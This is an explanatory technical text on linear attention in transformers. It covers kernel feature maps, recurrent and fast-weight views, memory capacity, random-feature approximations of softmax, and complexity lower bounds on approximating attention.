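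Take three tokens whose keys have the features (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) and whose values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The usual order computes a weight for every pair first:

| Query features | Weights on the three keys | Total weight | Weighted sum of values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | (4, 6) | (1.33, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | (8, 8) | (1.6, 1.6) |

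The other order goes through the keys once and gets

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\4&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=(2,3).$$

For the query (1, 1), adding the two rows of $S$ gives (8, 8), and dividing by 2 + 3 gives the same result as before. The first method needs nine weights for three tokens and a million for a thousand, while the second stores six numbers in both cases.

For a text of $n=100{,}000$ tokens with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, scoring every query against every key takes $n^2d\approx6.4\times10^{11}$ multiplications. With 64 features, building $S$ takes $nd^2\approx4.1\times10^{8}$, about 1,560 times fewer. Averaging the values doubles the first count, and reading from $S$ doubles the second, so the ratio stays the same.

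The gain in running time is smaller, because graphics processors are efficient at the large matrix products in softmax attention. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, wrote optimised code for both orders of the same calculation, using a kernel with more than $d$ features. The linear order became as fast as the quadratic one at about 16,000 tokens. At 131,000 tokens, the linear order ran about 11 times as fast as a leading implementation of softmax attention.

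### Choosing a kernel that factors

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used this reordering in *Transformers are RNNs* to build the linear transformer. They required only that the kernel be non-negative.

Attention with the exponential kernel cannot be reordered exactly, because no finite feature map reproduces the kernel. With $C$ features, the matrix of kernel values between any $C+1$ queries and $C+1$ keys has rank at most $C$, so its determinant is zero. For $\exp(qk)$ with queries 0 and 1 and keys 0 and 1, the matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, $e$) and determinant $e-1$, so one feature is not enough. The determinant is also nonzero for any larger number of distinct queries and equally many distinct keys on a line, which rules out every finite $C$.

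A polynomial kernel does have an exact finite map. For vectors with two entries,

$$(q\cdot k)^2=\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k),\qquad \varphi(x)=(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2).$$

Katharopoulos and colleagues count $d^2$ features for this kernel, so attention takes on the order of $nd^3$ operations when values also have $d$ entries. This is fewer than softmax attention needs once the text has more than $d^2$ tokens, or 4,096 for $d=64$. At 100,000 tokens, it is about 24 times fewer. They cited the 2019 kernel comparison by Tsai and colleagues as evidence that polynomial kernels work as well as the exponential one, though the squared dot product scored slightly worse in that comparison.

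The experiments in *Transformers are RNNs* use shorter sequences, so the paper uses a feature map that takes less computation and has only $d$ features. The map is $\varphi(x)=\mathrm{elu}(x)+1$, applied to each entry separately. It equals $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise, so it is always positive. The paper uses it instead of a ReLU because a ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so its gradient there is zero.

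This map does not approximate softmax. It defines another kernel, as the table shows for three keys at temperature 1.

| Query | Rule | Share of key (1, 0) | Share of key (0, 1) | Share of key (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | elu + 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| (10, 0) | Softmax | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (10, 0) | elu + 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

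Lengthening the query sharpens the softmax weights without limit, but under elu + 1 it soon stops having any effect, and the first key's share in this example never exceeds 0.6. The elu + 1 kernel also depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Its value for (1, 0) with itself is 5, while for (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, it is 5.8. When all the entries are positive, the kernel equals $q\cdot k$ plus $d$ plus the sums of the entries of $q$ and $k$, and those extra terms don't measure how well the two vectors match.

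Some feature maps estimate a chosen kernel correctly on average. *Flow-based Spectral Kernel Learning for Nonstationary Attention* (2026) notes that passing such features through elu + 1 changes the similarity function, so the estimate is no longer unbiased. The resulting kernel is still positive definite.

A model trained with elu + 1 can partly compensate. Entries far below zero have features close to zero, so training can find keys whose features barely overlap. But the number of features limits how much the attention weights can vary between queries. With a single feature, $\varphi(q)$ is one number, which cancels from the numerator and denominator. The weights become $\varphi(k_i)/\sum_j\varphi(k_j)$, so every query gets the same average.

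With $C$ non-negative features, the layer has $C$ such averages, one for each row of $S$ divided by the matching entry of $z$. The query affects only the proportions in which they are mixed. In the three-token example, the two averages are (2, 1) and (1.33, 2), and the query (1, 1) mixes them in the proportions 2/5 and 3/5. For a 100,000-token text, every output of an elu + 1 head with 64 features is therefore a mix of the same 64 averages. A softmax head can return almost exactly the value of a single key if that key scores higher than all the others and the temperature is low enough.

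### A recurrent network with a fixed state

A causal mask does not break the reordering. For token $t$, the sums run only over the tokens up to $t$, and each new token adds one term:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\varphi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\varphi(k_t).$$

The layer is then a recurrent network whose state is the pair $(S_t,z_t)$. With 64 features and 64-dimensional values, each head's state has 4,160 numbers regardless of sequence length. A softmax head must store every earlier key and value and read all of them to produce the next token. With 64-dimensional keys and values, that is 12.8 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

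Ghriss and Chakraborty rewrite the output for a fixed query as a running average. If $D_t=\varphi(q)\cdot z_t$ is the total weight so far, the output after token $t$ is

$$\frac{D_{t-1}}{D_t}\times(\text{previous output})+\frac{\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k_t)}{D_t}\,v_t .$$

Each new token therefore counts for less as the total grows, unless its key matches the query unusually well.

The recurrence is needed only for generating text. In training, the whole text is available, so the layer can process all positions in parallel, as a transformer does. A straightforward implementation would store $S_t$ for every position to compute gradients. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by deriving the gradients as running sums too.

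They tested the linear transformer on images and speech. In the results below, bits per pixel measure how well a model predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and phoneme errors measure mistakes in recognising speech sounds. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Softmax | Linear (elu + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), bits per pixel | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| Digit images generated per second | 0.45 | 142.8 |
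| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), bits per colour value | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Photographs generated per second | 0.004 | 17.85 |
| Speech recognition, phoneme error rate (%) | 5.12 | 8.08 |
| Speech recognition, seconds per training epoch | 2,711 | 824 |

The speed ratios for generation, which reach about 4,500, overstate linear attention's advantage because the softmax model, unlike current systems, did not store its keys and values between pixels. On CIFAR-10, each model trained for a week on one graphics processor, and the linear model made three times as many passes over the data, so its better score reflects faster training more than a better kernel. In speech recognition, softmax made over a third fewer errors. None of these experiments involved a language model. Irie and Gershman (2025) write in a later review, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, that this first linear transformer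 performs well below the quadratic one in practice.

### Fast weights

The recurrent form is older than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks in which one part, trained slowly by gradient descent, changes the weights of another part as the network reads its input. These quickly changing weights, called *fast weights*, serve as short-term memory. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that linear attention is a network of this type.

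To see this, drop the denominator and write $W_t$ for the transpose of $S_t$:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t\,\varphi(k_t)^{\top},\qquad \text{output}=W_t\,\varphi(q_t).$$

The second equation is an ordinary one-layer network with weight matrix $W_t$. The first equation changes $W_t$ at every token by an outer product, the matrix of every product of an entry of the value with an entry of the key's features. The learned query, key and value matrices are the slow weights. The equivalence is exact except for the division by $\varphi(q)\cdot z_t$, which the 1990s networks lack.

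Irie and Gershman trace the algebra further back. Ba and colleagues made the same derivation in 2016, four years before the linear transformer, for a fast-weight network that used its hidden state as both key and value. In 1964, Aizerman and colleagues showed that a linear classifier on features can be computed either by keeping a weight vector in feature space or by keeping the data and comparing each new point with them through a kernel. Linear attention uses the first method and standard attention the second. Keeping the weights takes less computation when there are more data points than features, but keeping the data is the only option when the feature map has infinitely many dimensions.

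Most later linear attentions omit the denominator, which their designers found unnecessary. The output is then a weighted sum instead of a weighted average, so it is no longer a Nadaraya–Watson estimate. Its size grows with the number of matching tokens. Negative weights also no longer risk a division by zero, so many recent models use the keys themselves as features. Their kernel is the plain dot product, which is a poor smoothing window.

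### How many pairs fit in the state

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and a query's features equal those of the stored key $k_i$. Reading from the state gives

$$W\varphi(k_i)=v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\varphi(k_j)\cdot\varphi(k_i)\big)\,v_j .$$

The first term is the value we want, and the sum is interference from every other pair. The sum is zero for every choice of values only if the key's features are orthogonal to those of all the other keys. A space with $C$ dimensions can contain at most $C$ mutually orthogonal vectors, so storing more than $C$ pairs must cause some interference. Schlag and colleagues tested this on a retrieval task with 64 features, and the linear transformer began to fail at about 60 pairs.

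Ghriss and Chakraborty use a theorem by Welch to bound the overlap from below. For $N>C$ unit vectors in $C$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap between two of them is at least

$$\frac{N-C}{C(N-1)} .$$

With 64 features and 1,000 keys, at least two of the keys must overlap by 0.12 or more. Even overlaps this small add up over many keys. The same theorem implies that the squared overlaps of a key with all the others sum, on average, to at least $N/C-1$. If the values have equal lengths and random directions, the interference is therefore typically as strong as the stored value when there are twice as many key-value pairs as features. With 1,000 pairs and 64 features, it is typically nearly four times as strong.

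Real keys can be worse than the best arrangement, because texts and images contain many similar items. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two causes. They consider $R$ randomly drawn features that approximate a kernel $K$ with $K(k,k)=1$, and values in random directions. The cosine of the angle between the retrieved value and the true one is then approximately

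$$\left[1+\frac{N-1}{R}+\sum_{j\neq i}K(k_i,k_j)^2\right]^{-1/2}.$$

More features shrink the second term. If the keys are dissimilar, a cosine of 0.95 needs about nine features per stored pair. Adding features does not affect the last term, which depends only on how similar the keys are under the kernel. If a key has three neighbours with similarity 0.8, its cosine cannot exceed about 0.59, however large the state is. With no constant fitted to the results, the formula closely matched measured retrieval on synthetic vectors and on representations of photographs and medical scans. It covers only queries that exactly equal a stored key.

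Interference does not always cause errors, because a language model only has to pick the right token, and a noisy vector may still be closest to the correct one. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to recall random key–value pairs. A state with 1,024 numbers, spread over four heads with 16-dimensional keys, held about 32 pairs, twice as many as one head can keep orthogonal. Across state sizes from 256 to 4,096 numbers, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers. Model width and head shape mattered much less. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew.

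With a vocabulary four times as large, the models needed 36 numbers per pair, as one would expect if the state stores a fixed amount of information per number. Half of the 8,192 tokens in the smaller vocabulary were values, so each value carries 12 bits, or 0.375 bits per number in the state. If the larger vocabulary was divided the same way, each value carries 14 bits, or 0.39 bits per number.

At the state size of one layer in a 340-million-parameter language model, this rule predicts a capacity of about 3,600 pairs. A single layer of plain linear attention trained only on this task recalled 3,018 of 4,096 pairs. Capacity is therefore limited, but the limit can be far above the number of orthogonal keys. This result doesn't establish whether ordinary training on text makes a model use that capacity.

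A larger state can store more key-value pairs, and enlarging it doesn't require many more parameters. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal et al., 2026) gives each token a second, short key and query and multiplies the two dot products, so the weight is $(q\cdot k)(q'\cdot k')$. The features of a product of two kernels are all the products of one feature from each, so a second key with $E$ entries makes the state $E$ times larger. In a recall test with 16-dimensional heads, setting $E=16$ let the model store roughly 16 times as many pairs with 8% more parameters outside the embeddings.

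Ghriss and Chakraborty instead use the squared dot product $(q\cdot k)^2$ of unit vectors. This gives a 64-dimensional key 2,080 distinct features and reduces an overlap of 0.12 between keys to 0.015 between their features. If feature overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, the number of keys that fit grows exponentially with the key dimension $p$. Their bound guarantees about 560 keys for $p=64$ and about 700,000 for $p=128$. The number does not grow exponentially if overlaps must stay below $1/p$. The bound counts only distinguishable keys and does not include the interference that accumulates when many values are added.

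### What other feature maps preserve

Designers of other fixed maps have tried to keep particular properties of softmax attention or of the dot product inside it.

A normalised average needs a positive denominator. With ReLU features, a token whose entries are all negative has a feature vector of zeros, so using it as the query gives 0/0. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies attention to electronic chip design, therefore uses elu + 1 plus a constant of $10^{-6}$, which also keeps the denominator away from zero early in training. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026), a method for converting image transformers to linear attention, compared softmax, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), ReLU and elu + 1 as feature maps. The model with elu + 1 had the lowest training loss, but this result covers only one kind of model and doesn't measure recall in long texts.

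Ghriss and Chakraborty also analyse the map $\varphi(x)=(x,|x|)$, which adds the vector's length as one more entry. Its kernel is $q\cdot k+|q||k|$, which is never negative, keeps the whole dot product and does not depend on the choice of axes. But its window is very wide. The normalised features of two keys overlap by at most 0.2 only if the keys point at least about 127 degrees apart, and no three keys can all be that far from one another.

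ReLU discards the match when a query and a key both have a large negative entry in the same position, even though that match raises their dot product. *UCAN* (2026), a model for sharpening low-resolution images, tried the map $[\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)]$, which keeps positive and negative parts in separate features. The ranking of its outputs agreed better with softmax, but the scores still grew without bound, so *UCAN* uses a learned feature map instead. *PolaFormer* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) splits each value into two halves, weighting one by the entries where query and key have the same sign and the other by the entries where their signs differ. Learned coefficients then scale the two results, so the layer can use information from opposite signs without producing a negative weight.

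Linear attention tends to spread its weights more evenly than softmax. FLatten counters this by raising each ReLU feature to a power and rescaling the vector to its original length, which turns the vector towards the axis of its largest entry. For example, cubing the entries of (2, 1) and (1, 2) lowers the cosine between them from 0.8 to 0.25. Meng and colleagues learn a separate power for each dimension, and report gains of up to 4.6% on image tasks from this and another change combined.

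Linear attention can include a factor that depends on two positions only if the factor can be written as a product of a query part and a key part, or as a sum of such products. The cosine qualifies because $\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b$. The cosFormer model uses this identity to favour nearby tokens, which doubles the number of features. An exponential of a signed distance also splits this way, and *PhysEDA* multiplies its features by such exponentials. These factors vary by orders of magnitude across a chip, so the model normalises the vectors before applying elu + 1.

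In a text with a causal mask, every key comes before its query, so a weight that decays as $\lambda^{t-i}$ splits in this way too. The layer does not need to store the two parts, because multiplying the whole state by $\lambda$ before adding each new token has the same effect:

$$S_t=\lambda S_{t-1}+\varphi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}.$$

Irie and Gershman list this as the update rule of RetNet, a 2023 model. Later models compute $\lambda$ from the text at each step, or erase the value the state already holds for a key before writing a new one.

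## How cheaply can softmax attention be approximated with a guarantee?

Random features estimate the softmax kernel in linear time and are correct on average, but the number of features needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the squared length of the vectors. Algorithms that guarantee a small error on every input are much faster than quadratic only when the queries and keys are short or have very few dimensions. Otherwise, theorists have shown that a much faster algorithm for attention would also give a fast way to find two vectors with no 1 in common, an old search problem for which nobody has a fast algorithm. Their proofs originally relied on a stronger hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, but the proofs only need the search problem to be hard. These limits apply to guarantees over all inputs, so a method can still be fast and accurate on the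 inputs that trained models produce.

### Random features for the exponential

No finite feature map reproduces $\exp(q\cdot k)$ exactly, but this kernel is an average of infinitely many products, each of a function of $q$ and a function of $k$. The Performer (Choromanski et al., 2021) estimates the average from a random sample of these products. To keep the formulas short, we divide every query and key by $\sqrt\tau$ beforehand, which removes the temperature from the kernel.

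Let $\omega$ be a random vector with $d$ independent standard normal entries. For any fixed vector $u$, the average of $\exp(\omega\cdot u)$ is $\exp(|u|^2/2)$. Setting $u=q+k$ gives

$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\omega\cdot q-|q|^2/2}\;e^{\omega\cdot k-|k|^2/2}\right]=\exp\!\left(\frac{|q+k|^2-|q|^2-|k|^2}{2}\right)=\exp(q\cdot k).$$

The layer draws $m$ such vectors once and uses them for every token. Its feature map has entries $\varphi_j(x)=\exp(\omega_j\cdot x-|x|^2/2)/\sqrt m$, and the rest of the computation is ordinary linear attention, which takes time proportional to $nmd$. Every feature is positive, so the denominator is never zero and the output is a weighted average of the values. The kernel estimates are unbiased, but the output is a ratio of two estimates, so it is unbiased only in the limit of many features.

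The variance follows from the same formula. The average of the squared product is $\exp(2|q+k|^2-|q|^2-|k|^2)$. Dividing by the squared kernel, $\exp(2\,q\cdot k)$, leaves $\exp(|q+k|^2)$, so with $m$ independent draws

$$\text{relative variance}=\frac{\exp(|q+k|^2)-1}{m}.$$

| $\lvert q+k\rvert^2$ | Features for a relative standard deviation of 1 | Features for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 172 |
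| 4 | 54 | 5,360 |
| 9 | 8,102 | 810,000 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 890 million |
| 32 | 79 trillion | 7,900 trillion |

If $q=k$ and $|q|^2=4$, then $|q+k|^2=16$, and even with about nine million features the error is as large as the kernel value. A similar problem arises in an untrained transformer with 64-dimensional keys. If the query and key entries have variance 1, dividing the vectors by $\sqrt\tau=\sqrt8$ gives $|q|^2\approx|k|^2\approx8$. Then $|q+k|^2\approx16$ for an unrelated query and key, but $|q+k|^2\approx32$ when the key equals the query, so the best match, which matters most for the output, is the hardest to estimate.

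The average is hard to estimate by sampling because rare draws dominate it. Half of it comes from draws whose component along $q+k$ exceeds $|q+k|$. When $|q+k|=4$, about one draw in 32,000 does, so a layer with a few hundred features usually has no such draws. The median of a single product is $\exp(-(|q|^2+|k|^2)/2)$, which does not depend on $q\cdot k$. A typical feature therefore gives all keys of the same length about the same weight, and a Performer with too few features tends to produce flatter attention than softmax.

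### Sines and cosines, and orthogonal draws

An older method, random Fourier features, starts from the Gaussian form of attention. It uses the identity

$$e^{-|q-k|^2/2}=\mathbb E\left[\cos\omega\cdot(q-k)\right]=\mathbb E\left[\cos(\omega\cdot q)\cos(\omega\cdot k)+\sin(\omega\cdot q)\sin(\omega\cdot k)\right],$$

and then multiplies by the length factors $e^{|q|^2/2}$ and $e^{|k|^2/2}$. Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, attribute the method's unstable training to the negative values of sine and cosine.

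The variance explains why those values do harm. With $m$ draws, the estimate of the Gaussian factor has standard deviation $(1-e^{-|q-k|^2})/\sqrt{2m}$. The estimate is exact when $q=k$, but for distant keys its standard deviation approaches $1/\sqrt{2m}$ however small the true value is. With 256 draws and $|q-k|^2=16$, again typical of an untrained 64-dimensional head, the true factor is 0.0003 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so nearly half the estimates are negative. If one key equals the query and 999 others of the same length lie at that distance, the true sum of the Gaussian factors is about 1.3, and the errors of the distant keys add up to roughly the same size. The estimated denominator can then be near zero or negative, and dividing by it produces huge outputs. Positive features are least accurate for close matches, but with them the layer always returns a weighted average.

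The Performer also makes its draws orthogonal to one another without changing the distribution of each draw, which keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers its variance. The variance depends on the average of the product $\exp(\omega_1\cdot u)\exp(\omega_2\cdot u)=\exp((\omega_1+\omega_2)\cdot u)$ for two draws, with $u=q+k$. The direction of $\omega_1+\omega_2$ is uniformly random, so for a given squared length $s$ the average is a power series in $s$ with positive coefficients, and hence convex. For orthogonal draws, $s=|\omega_1|^2+|\omega_2|^2$. For independent draws, $s$ also contains $2\,\omega_1\cdot\omega_2$, which is zero on average but fluctuates, and fluctuation raises the average of a convex function. The average product is therefore lower for orthogonal draws than for independent draws. Since independent draws have zero covariance, orthogonal draws have negative covariance, and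 their errors partly cancel.

Orthogonal draws reduce the variance, but only slightly when $|q+k|^2$ is large and the variance is highest. With 64 draws in 64 dimensions, orthogonality cuts the variance by about a quarter when $|q+k|^2=1$ and by about an eighth when $|q+k|^2=4$. Because the products are positive, their covariance cannot fall below minus the squared mean, so orthogonality lowers the relative variance of a block of 64 draws by less than 1. At $|q+k|^2=16$, the relative variance is about 139,000.

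### How many features a trained layer needs

The variance formula covers any pair of vectors, whereas a trained layer meets only the queries and keys that its inputs produce. Nishikawa and colleagues measure how complex the kernel is on those inputs. Compute the kernel between many sampled vectors, divide the resulting matrix by the number of samples, and call its eigenvalues $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ For an error level $\lambda$, the *degrees of freedom* are approximately

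$$N_\lambda=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ adds nearly 1 to the sum and one far below adds almost nothing, so $N_\lambda$ is roughly the number of directions in feature space that matter at this accuracy. For example, with $\lambda=0.01$, eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give $N_\lambda\approx0.99+0.91+0.5+0.09\approx2.5$.

Nishikawa and colleagues, building on a 2017 analysis by Bach, prove that a number of features proportional to $N_\lambda\log N_\lambda$ is enough to control the average error of both the kernel and the kernel-weighted sum of the values. This requires drawing the features from a density that depends on the inputs and dividing each feature by the square root of that density. The density favours the draws that contribute most on the actual data, so drawing from the plain Gaussian takes more features for the same error.

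Sampling from the best density is usually intractable, so the practical method trains the features instead. It sets one error level for the whole model, estimates $N_\lambda$ for each layer from sampled data, and chooses each layer's number of features accordingly. It then trains each layer's features separately to imitate that layer's softmax attention. Nishikawa and colleagues converted the pretrained models GPT-2 and Pythia-1B this way. The required number of features differed substantially between layers, and the converted models were more accurate than models with the same number of features in every layer.

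The theorem bounds the error averaged over the input distribution, so the error on an unusual text could still be large. It also assumes that queries and keys come from the same distribution, which may not be true in a transformer with separate query and key matrices.

### Sampling keys with density-estimation data structures

Random features summarise all the keys before any query arrives. KDEformer (Zandieh, Han and colleagues, 2023) samples the keys instead. The softmax denominator is a density estimate, so KDEformer approximates it with a data structure that does not visit every key. It uses the same structure to estimate each key's influence across all the queries, samples keys in proportion to that influence, and multiplies only the sampled part of the attention matrix by the values.

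Plain random sampling estimates $\mu$, the average height of the Gaussian bumps at a query on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging the heights of $m$ randomly chosen keys. The estimate has relative variance at most $1/(m\mu)$. If a tenth of the keys lie very close to the query, 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of at most about 10%, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or ten million. If only one key in 100,000 lies near the query, the same accuracy can take about ten million samples, as many as there are keys in the longer text. Density-estimation structures group nearby points together so that keys close to a query are sampled more often. This reduces the number of samples, but sparse regions still need more than crowded ones.

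Keys of unequal length make the problem harder, because each bump in the attention denominator is multiplied by a weight $\exp(|k_i|^2/2)$. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, point out that these weights can differ by a factor of $\exp(dB^2/2)$ when keys have $d$ entries of size at most $B$. For 64 entries of size up to 1, the factor can reach $8\times10^{13}$. A fast method whose error is relative to the total weight must compute with extreme precision, because a long key far from the query can dominate the total while contributing almost nothing to the answer. KDEformer therefore runs in subquadratic time only under bounds on the entries or on other properties of the data.

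### Short vectors

To compare guarantees that hold for every input, theorists fix the number of keys $n$, the dimension $d$ and a bound $B$ on the entries of the queries and keys. They assume that the values lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are proportional to $\exp(q\cdot k/d)$. Dividing by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$ changes only the scale of $B$. They usually study $d$ proportional to $\log n$, as is the smallest dimension at which $n$ keys can be well separated.

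Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the time needed to approximate attention depends on how the bound $B$ on the size of the entries compares with $\sqrt{\log n}$. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, attention can be approximated in almost linear time, $n^{1+o(1)}$, with an error that shrinks like any chosen power of $1/n$. If $B$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, achieving some such error requires $n^{2-o(1)}$ time, assuming a hypothesis explained below.

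The fast algorithm is a linear attention with a polynomial kernel. Scores lie between $-B^2$ and $B^2$, and a polynomial of low degree $p$ approximates the exponential well on a short interval. A polynomial of degree $p$ in $q\cdot k$ has an exact feature map with $\binom{d+p}{p}$ features. This number is $n^{o(1)}$ as long as $p$ grows more slowly than $\log n$, but it can still be large. In 12 dimensions, degree 3 takes 455 features and degree 6 takes 18,564.

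The guaranteed fast algorithm covers only inputs on which softmax spreads its weight over a great many keys. Scores differ by at most $2B^2$, so no key can have a weight above $e^{2B^2}/n$. Below the threshold, where $B^2$ grows more slowly than $\log n$, this bound is $n^{-1+o(1)}$, so no key can hold a constant share of the attention. Concentrating on one key among $n$ requires a score gap of about $\log n$, by the earlier formula for attention dispersion.

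### Few dimensions

Alman and Song's algorithm slows down exponentially as $B^2$ grows. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes this exponential dependence when the dimension $d$ is fixed. Its algorithm takes about $n^{2-1/d}$ time, up to polylogarithmic factors in $n$, $B$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so even a very low temperature adds little to the running time.

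In one dimension, the algorithm works as follows for a positive query $q$:

1. Sort the keys. The largest key has the highest score.
2. Discard every key whose score is more than $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ below the highest. For $n=100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ the cutoff is 18.4, and all the discarded keys together have less than 0.001 of the weight.
3. Subtract a constant from the remaining scores, which the softmax cancels. They now span an interval of length 18.4, so a polynomial of fairly low degree approximates the exponential.
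4. Expand the polynomial into powers of $q$ times sums of the form $\sum_i k_i^b v_i$. The remaining keys form one run in the sorted order, so each sum is the difference of two stored running totals.

Each query then takes logarithmic work. In higher dimensions, the keys within the cutoff lie on the far side of a plane perpendicular to the query. No single ordering of the keys keeps those within the cutoff contiguous for every query, so the algorithm needs a geometric search structure, which determines the exponent.

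Huang and Chen found a faster method in November 2026. It also discards keys far below the maximum, but covers the remaining query–key pairs with blocks and reduces each block to a problem with one fewer dimension. For $d\ge2$, its running time grows as $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives both exponents and the resulting saving for 100,000 tokens, ignoring those factors.

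| Dimension | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Saving | Exponent, Huang and Chen | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 316× | 1 | 100,000× |
| 4 | 1.75 | 18× | 1.33 | 2,150× |
| 8 | 1.875 | 4.2× | 1.6 | 100× |
| 64 | 1.984 | 1.2× | 1.939 | 2.0× |

At $d=64$, the logarithmic factors would easily cancel a twofold saving, so these algorithms are useful for attention heads only if the queries or keys span very few dimensions. Gupta and colleagues show that their exponent depends on the smaller of the query and key ranks, so a 64-dimensional head whose keys span four dimensions counts as four-dimensional.

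In four or more dimensions, an attention algorithm with a smaller exponent than Huang and Chen's would also speed up a well-studied problem in computational geometry. The problem is to find, for each of $n$ queries, the largest inner product with any of $n$ points, and the exponents in the table match the best known for it. For integer vectors, one attention call solves this problem, with the points as both keys and values and the inverse temperature set to eight times $\log_2(n+1)$, rounded up. The inner product of the output with the query is then a softmax average of the scores, which lies within 1/8 of the maximum. If the attention error is also small enough, rounding to the nearest integer gives the maximum exactly.

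The speedup disappears once the dimension grows with $n$. Gupta and colleagues prove near-quadratic hardness when the dimension is $2^{\Theta(\log^*n)}$ and entries can be as large as a power of $n$. Here $\log^*n$ is the number of times you take the base-2 logarithm to get from $n$ to 1, which is at most 5 for any $n$ up to $2^{65536}$. Huang and Chen carry over a later result by Saha, Xu and Ye that covers essentially any dimension that grows without limit, however slowly.

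### Why a crude guarantee is also out of reach

Alman and Song's lower bound rules out only errors as small as $n^{-C}$ for some large constant $C$, which left open a linear-time algorithm with an error of $n^{-100}$, or even 0.1. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, published by Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues in September 2026, closed this gap. When the values lie between 0 and 1, always outputting 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. The paper proves that no algorithm running in $n^{2-q}$ time, for any fixed $q>0$, can guarantee a smaller error on every input, at dimensions of order $\log n$ and entries of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. Such an algorithm also can't guarantee a relative error below 1, the error from always outputting 0.

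| Lower bound | Dimension | Entry size | Additive error that fast algorithms cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Song | $\log n$ | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | some power of $1/n$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | $2^{\Theta(\log^* n)}$ | a power of $n$ | some constant |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | $\log n$ | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | anything below 1/2 |

The proof uses attention to detect close pairs. Given two sets of $n$ binary vectors, the problem is to find a pair, one from each set, that differ in the fewest positions. Under the same hypothesis, Rubinstein proved in 2018 that this takes near-quadratic time even if the answer only has to be within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. Haverbeck and colleagues turn the first set into queries and the second into keys with value 1, and add $n$ dummy keys with score 0 and value 0. For a threshold $t$, they scale and shift the scores so that a pair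 differing in at most $t$ positions scores at least $2\ln n$, and a pair differing in at least $(1+\varepsilon)t$ positions scores at most $-\ln n$.

The dummy keys have a total weight of $n$. If a query has a close partner, the real keys have a total weight of at least $n^2$, so the output is at least $n/(n+1)$. If all the real keys are far away, their total weight is at most $n\times1/n=1$, so the output is at most $1/(n+1)$. For 1,000 keys, these bounds are about 0.999 and 0.001, so even a crude approximation can distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test for each of the roughly $\log n$ possible thresholds finds a close pair.

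Language models usually generate text one token at a time against stored keys and values. Even after any polynomial amount of preprocessing of this stored data, answering a new query with a guarantee takes almost as long as reading all the keys. This follows from the same proof, because the keys and values depend on only one of the two sets. Haverbeck and colleagues also consider *sparse* attention, in which a single key is known to hold a constant share of the weight and the algorithm only has to return a small set of keys containing that share. They show that this task is just as hard by shifting the keys by random amounts so that one close key dominates the others.

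A linear attention that summarises the text in a fixed-size state has another limit, which holds without any hypothesis. Suppose each of $n$ well-separated keys has random bits as its value, and the temperature is low. Softmax then returns almost exactly the bits of whichever key the query equals. The same bits can be recovered from any approximation with an error safely below 1/2, so its state must be able to store the bits of all $n$ keys. An elu + 1 head with 64 features and 64-dimensional values has a state of 4,160 numbers, or 66,560 bits at 16 bits per number. With 64 random bits per value, a state of this size cannot match softmax to that accuracy on more than 1,040 keys, whatever the feature map.

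### The hypotheses behind the lower bounds

Nobody can yet prove, without unproven assumptions, that a general-purpose computer needs quadratic time for problems like these. Researchers instead prove that a fast algorithm for the task would give a fast algorithm for another task, one for which nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades of trying. Haverbeck and colleagues, like Alman and Song, assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns logical formulas.

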